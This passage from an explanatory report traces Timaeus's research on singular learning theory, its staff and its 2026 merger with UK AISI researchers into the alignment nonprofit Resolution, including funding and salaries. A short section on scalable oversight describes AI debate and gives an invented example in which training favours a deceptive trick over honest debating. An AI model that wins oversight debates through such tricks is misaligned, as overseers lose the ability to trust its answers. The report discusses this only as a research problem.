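Copies with a higher LLC needed a finer grid, as the theory predicts. Over long stretches of training, the points for each model lay close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

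That number is weaker evidence than it seems. The fits leave out some of the copies. The LLC and the precision a model needs both rise through most of training, so almost anything else that grew steadily during training would show a strong correlation too. Comparing models that had trained for equally long but had different LLCs would be a harder test. The match with theory is also uncertain. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the results section describes a straight line for the number of values itself. The two can be hard to tell apart over a short range. The formula is for very small increases in loss, and 0.5 isn't very small, although other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

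Other ways of damaging the models gave mixed results. When the team replaced large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the largest model stopped following this pattern late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each parameter gave the expected results, while adding the same amount of noise to all of them gave more complicated results. The results of removing whole attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

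Even so, the paper uses compression to provide one of the few independent tests of LLC estimates in models this large. The result supports using the estimates to rank copies of a model, but not reading much into their exact values. Those values still depend on the sampler's settings, and the setting that theory recommends was too unstable to use.

### UK AISI, the universities and the Gradient Institute

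Timaeus announced two projects with UK AISI in early 2025. One was to look for theoretical limits to model compression and work out what they imply for the theft of a model's parameters, since a smaller file is easier to steal. Timaeus hoped to finish by April.

The compression paper, which appeared in October, very probably came out of this project. UK AISI funded it, and Lau was working there by then. The acknowledgements also include thanks to Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who later helped to found Resolution. But the paper covers only the first half of the plan. It doesn't estimate how small a thief could make a model, and it leaves the consequences for security to future work.

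In the second project, Timaeus wanted to use SLT to find out whether an AI model had passed a test by memorising answers or by learning something more general. None of the papers it had listed by January 2026 has a title that matches this project, but a January 2025 paper by Liam Carroll with Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet is relevant. Some of their small transformers first learned a general method and later replaced it with one that relied on memorised tasks. LLC estimates showed that the memorising solution was more complex, and increasingly so as the number of tasks grew.

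In the post that Timaeus jointly funded at the Gradient Institute, another nonprofit, Carroll was building SLT-based tools for AI safety assurance, according to the institute's profile *Liam Carroll*. He had written his 2021 master's thesis, on phase transitions in neural networks, at Melbourne under Murfet, Timaeus's research director.

Susan Wei became an associate professor at Monash University in December 2024, according to her website, after six and a half years at the University of Melbourne. The original LLC paper already listed her Monash address in its September 2024 version, perhaps because she had accepted the job by then. Her move meant that the paper's two senior authors had both left Melbourne within a few months of each other.

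Monash and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute were the two partners in a programme on the mathematics of AI safety, held at the University of Sydney from 3 November to 12 December 2025. The organisers wanted to introduce mathematicians to the subject and to work out its main questions with people at the forefront of AI development. Wei may have been the link to Monash, but Timaeus didn't name her in its notice of the event.

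There is no documented formal agreement between Timaeus and either university. The documented links with Melbourne are joint papers by individuals and Adam's double affiliation. Those with Monash are Wei's earlier work with the group and the Sydney programme. Wei lists no post at Timaeus in her CV, but it seems to date from around the start of 2025, so it couldn't include a later one.

### Where the early contributors went

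George Wang, one of the first two research assistants, stayed at Timaeus. Wang was first author of an August 2025 paper on the development of a language model and still listed a Timaeus address in January 2026.

Lau had been a doctoral student at Melbourne since 2020, under Wei and Murfet, before moving to UK AISI, which was funding Timaeus's work. Lau continued to collaborate with Timaeus after the move. Farrugia-Roberts went to the University of Oxford and kept writing papers with the group, including the one on reinforcement learning.

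Zach Furman published a set of SLT exercises in August 2024 and co-authored the attention-head paper that October. Furman's next job is undocumented, as is Gietelink Oldenziel's work after early 2024. The job adverts of 2025 and 2026 don't mention Gietelink Oldenziel, but they name only interviewers and managers, so this doesn't establish that he had left.

In the table, "by" marks the earliest date on which a source shows someone in a role. The person may have started well before then.

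| Person | Role | Dates | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Hoogland | Executive director | From October 2023 | Timaeus |
| Stan van Wingerden | Operations and finance; then Director of Engineering | From October 2023; engineering by August 2025 | Timaeus |
| Daniel Murfet | Founder; Director of Research | Staff from early 2025; earlier title uncertain | Melbourne, then Timaeus |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Strategy and outreach | From October 2023; end undocumented | Timaeus and University College London |
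| Marco Cozzi | Undocumented | Start undocumented; at Timaeus before June 2026 | Timaeus |
| George Wang | Research assistant; later title undocumented | From October 2023 to at least January 2026 | Timaeus |
| Sai Niranjan | Research assistant | October 2023; later dates undocumented | Timaeus |
| Zach Furman | Research assistant | By February 2024; undocumented after October 2024 | Independent, then Timaeus |
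| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Researcher; exact title undocumented | At Timaeus by mid-2024; at Oxford by January 2026 | Krueger's lab and Timaeus, then Oxford |
| Liam Carroll | Researcher | By mid-2024; end undocumented | Gradient Institute, part-funded by Timaeus |
| Edmund Lau | Collaborator | At UK AISI by October 2025 | Melbourne, then UK AISI |
| Susan Wei | Collaborator | At Monash from December 2024 | Melbourne, then Monash |
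| Garrett Baker | Researcher; exact title undocumented | By April 2025 | Timaeus |
| Einar Urdshals | Researcher; exact title undocumented | By October 2025 | Timaeus |
| Maxwell Adam | Researcher; exact title undocumented | By October 2025 | Melbourne and Timaeus |
| Jin Hwa Lee | Collaborator | October 2025 | University College London |
| Chris Elliott, David Quarel | Researchers; exact titles undocumented | By January 2026 | Timaeus |
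| Andrew Gordon, William Snell | Researchers; exact titles undocumented | By January 2026 | Timaeus |

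## The move into Resolution, from June 2026

In June 2026 four people from Timaeus and three from UK AISI launched Sequent, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A startup in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, had launched under the same name about a month before them, and a friend and former colleague was behind it. After talking to the startup, they renamed the nonprofit Resolution about two weeks after its launch.

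The new name has two meanings. In logic, resolution is a method of proof that combines two statements to get a third. For example, it derives B from "A or B" and "not A". In algebraic geometry, resolution of singularities takes a shape with sharp points or crossings and describes it in new coordinates where it is smooth. The curve $y^2 = x^3$ has a sharp point at the origin, but setting $x = t^2$ and $y = t^3$ describes the whole curve with one smooth coordinate, $t$. Watanabe built SLT on this technique, so the name suits Timaeus's side of the merger too.

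### The founders and the staff who followed

When Resolution announced its founding team, it listed people's previous jobs but left out most of their new ones. Irving introduced himself as Resolution's chief scientist at a public debate in August 2026, according to *Transcript* by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026). MATS's profile *Alex Holness-Tofts* lists Holness-Tofts as a cofounder.

| Founder | Job before the merger | Role at Resolution |
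|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief Scientist, UK AISI | Chief scientist |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Strategy and operations for UK AISI's £30 million Alignment Project | Cofounder; other title undocumented |
| Jacob Pfau | Alignment Team, UK AISI | Title undocumented |
| Daniel Murfet | Director of Research, Timaeus | Title undocumented |
| Jesse Hoogland | Executive director, Timaeus | Title undocumented |
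| Stan van Wingerden | Director of Engineering, Timaeus | Title undocumented |
| Marco Cozzi | Undocumented post at Timaeus | Title undocumented |

Billy Snikkers and Will Troiani also moved. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, September 2026) lists Resolution as the affiliation of both men and of Murfet. Three of its four authors were at Timaeus for most of the work, almost certainly these three, since the fourth, Rumi Salazar, is at the University of Melbourne. Troiani was one of the five Melbourne doctoral students on Timaeus's first list of collaborators, so he seems to have joined its staff before the merger.

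Other Timaeus researchers were also joining, but Resolution didn't name them at the launch. No record shows whether they included George Wang, Garrett Baker, Einar Urdshals or any of the others who wrote papers at Timaeus in 2025 and early 2026. Gietelink Oldenziel isn't listed as a founder, and his position in 2026 is also undocumented.

### Why they merged

The founders mainly argued that each group had something the other lacked. The researchers from UK AISI brought expertise in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges which one won. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

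Scalable oversight can specify the target behaviour during training, but it is hard to design without knowing what the model is likely to learn in response. SLT is supposed to help researchers predict that. Resolution compared SLT to providing knobs and scalable oversight to choosing their settings. SLT might show researchers when to intervene in training, but it can't determine what behaviour they should want, which scalable oversight could help them decide.

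Debate illustrates why oversight might need a theory of learning. A proof that honesty wins between perfect debaters is useless if practical training never produces such debaters. SLT's formula for which solution a Bayesian learner favours suggests one way this could happen. Suppose honest debating has a loss 0.01 lower than some simple trick, but an LLC that is higher by 4. After 1,000 examples, the formula penalises the trick by 10 for its higher loss and honest debating by about 28 for its higher LLC, so the learner favours the trick. After 10,000 examples, the penalties are 100 and about 37, so the learner favours honest debating.

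These numbers are invented, and the formula is for one learner with a fixed task, whereas each debater faces an opponent that is also learning. The founders said they expected this kind of exchange between the two fields, but gave no case where SLT had already improved an oversight method. Their evidence was their experience working together on earlier projects.

They also argued that separate organisations would exchange ideas too slowly. If two groups compare notes every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, the groups get about six chances to learn from each other.

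Money and security were also reasons. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, which is expensive, and the founders expected one large organisation to raise the money more easily than several small ones. They also expected AI companies to withhold their most advanced models from outside groups with weak security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects.

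The founders believe that theory makes automated research safer, because people can check an AI system's ideas both by proof and by experiment. Recent progress encouraged them, including AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. But they weren't confident that automation would work in time. Choosing which theorem to prove takes judgement, and mistakes of judgement are hard to catch.

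The founders chose not to join an AI company, though doing so would have solved the problem of access to models. They thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely empirical. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only evidence that alignment is hard. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed that independence in his newsletter.

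In the August debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf.

### Who directs the research

Resolution planned to have a handful of research directors, each with wide freedom over a team's research, culture and hiring. All report to Irving. Hoogland and Murfet led Timaeus, but neither heads research at Resolution. Murfet is an obvious candidate to direct the work on learning theory, although no public source confirms that he does.

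SLT was the reason for founding Timaeus, but at Resolution's launch it was only one part of learning theory, which was one of five possible research areas. The others were scalable oversight, game theory, heuristic arguments (informal reasoning about what a model knows or how likely it is to do something rare) and personas (the patterns of character in a model's behaviour). The founders planned to start with only some of the five, and said the final selection would depend on which directors joined.

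This structure is meant to keep the strengths of small alignment groups in a larger organisation. The founders thought such groups succeed because they have a clear focus, strong-minded leaders and little need for coordination. Directors control hiring in their own areas, but Resolution didn't explain how it would divide the budget between them, so it is unclear what happens when they compete for money or computing power.

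The agent foundations team is an early sign of how much independence a team at Resolution can have. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how minds form concepts, reason and make decisions. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, team member Jeremy Gillen wrote that joining wasn't an endorsement of all the other work at Resolution. Gillen considers delaying or stopping the race towards superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research. Gillen had also worried that automating alignment research might make AI more capable, but his best guess was that Resolution would avoid that kind of work.

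### The Coefficient Giving grant and salaries

At the launch, the founders hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. They got $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, six weeks after their first conversation with it. The base grant is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results.

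Coefficient Giving had already made two grants to Timaeus in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the new grant is Coefficient Giving's largest in AI safety to date. Manifund used the grant to argue for funding projects early. It credited 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, to Timaeus, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, Manifund's own first grant to Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million. But the 20% is a guess, and the money a group raises later is a better measure of its success with funders than of the value of its research.

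Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, while Timaeus had about a dozen people. Resolution also pays far more. The table gives the annual salaries advertised for research engineers on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, where the job was still open in November 2026.

| Level | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $236,000 | $141,000 |
| 4 | $346,000 | $208,000 |
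| 5 | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| 6 | $670,000 | $402,000 |
| 7 | $930,000 | $738,000 |

Resolution's lowest in-person salary is higher than the most that Timaeus offered in January 2026, about $208,000 a year. Staff also get healthcare, five weeks' holiday and a pension contribution. Sixty people at level 5 would cost about $27 million a year in salaries, so the base grant would pay them for four years if Resolution spent nothing on computing. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

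### Experienced researchers and newcomers

The founders saw a danger in hiring experienced researchers for Resolution. Too few were available to start new groups, which already made it hard for funders to spend money on alignment. Resolution also had no plans at first to take on anyone who needed substantial mentoring. It acknowledged that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, and that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations for new ideas.

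Timaeus, by contrast, had relied on research assistants such as Wang and on doctoral students from the start. Two of those students, Troiani and Edmund Lau, later worked for the organisations that came together in 2026. A newcomer seeking a first job like Wang's would probably not have been hired under Resolution's initial policy.

The founders' proposed remedies mostly relied on other organisations. They were talking to groups that train researchers, and hoped to share tools for automated research with them. They planned to publish openly by default, encourage funders to support smaller groups, and perhaps pass on some of their own money. They also asked for ideas about creating posts like postdoctoral fellowships, in which younger researchers could follow their own agendas.

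The base grant includes a small budget for alignment research outside Resolution and for shared services for the wider field. Holness-Tofts, who earlier co-founded the training programmes LASR and Leaf, has a MATS profile that focuses on founding organisations and building the field.

The policy on junior staff may be softening at Resolution. The agent foundations team plans to hire interns and junior researchers, but only after it has recruited more experienced people. A new philosophy team will study questions such as what honesty means for an AI model. Its advert, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists mentoring junior researchers as a possible duty of senior staff. However, new hires usually start at level 3 or 4, which is for strong researchers who can already carry a well-defined project from start to finish. Neither team has promised anything like Timaeus's original research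 assistant posts.

The worry about senior researchers is harder to assess. The agent foundations team starts with Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, who want to continue a tradition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment nonprofit. Garrabrant's work once seemed to Murfet to have little to do with SLT, but the two are now in the same organisation. Whether the field has gained depends on what the five would otherwise have done. If they would have started or led separate groups, Resolution has made the shortage worse.

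Fourteen people have been publicly named as staff or incoming staff: these five, Snikkers, Troiani and the seven founders. The true total is probably higher, since the launch announcement left out some of the researchers who were joining.

### What became of Timaeus and its university ties

Manifund described Timaeus as merging into Resolution. UK AISI contributed only staff and remains a government institute. It is not documented whether Timaeus's legal entity has closed, become part of Resolution or survived without staff. Timaeus appears to have stopped operating as a separate organisation, since its leaders have moved to Resolution and at least two of its researchers now list Resolution as their affiliation.

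At least one research project continued after the move. Snikkers and colleagues had funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, although Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder. The agency's money most likely dates from the project's time at Timaeus.

The project tested susceptibility, a measure that Timaeus had developed for language models, on machines simple enough for researchers to know exactly how they work. Each machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between five internal states according to a table of rules, and then accepts or rejects the string. The task was to accept strings containing an A or a 0. The team collected 38,019 machines that gave the right answer on every test string, so it couldn't tell them apart by their answers alone. Some machines sent accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate states,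 while in others the two kinds of string shared some of those states.

The researchers allowed each rule to be misread with some probability, which turns the collection of separate machines into a continuous landscape. They then estimated how each rule would respond if one string counted for more. This gives a table for each machine, with a row for every string and a column for every rule. The team proved that if a machine has separate routes, every row in two blocks of its table is a mixture of at most two basic patterns. The estimates agreed with the theorem. In this collection the reverse was also true, so this property identified exactly the machines with separate routes. This is a cleaner test than a language model allows, because nobody knows a language model's true structure, but success on machines with five states is weak evidence of how well the method works on large networks.

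Salazar, one of the two equal first authors, had a Melbourne Research Scholarship. So university students could still do leading work with Murfet after the merger, even though Resolution wasn't hiring beginners. No formal agreement between Resolution and Melbourne is documented, nor is any link with Monash.

Melbourne seems to matter less to Resolution than it did to Timaeus, which had one of its three hubs there. Resolution planned a large office in Berkeley, with people in London, Melbourne and elsewhere working remotely. By November, the research engineer post was open in Berkeley and London, and to remote workers only in exceptional cases. The remote salary is about 40% lower at most levels, which would make the job less attractive to people in Melbourne. Existing staff there may have different terms.

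Some of the Australian research continues with other support. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a November 2026 paper, uses Timaeus's measure. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, provided the computing power and supported one author, "RH", through a doctoral programme. RH is very probably Rohan Hitchcock, another of the five Melbourne students on Timaeus's first list, who also helped Snikkers and colleagues with their sampling methods.
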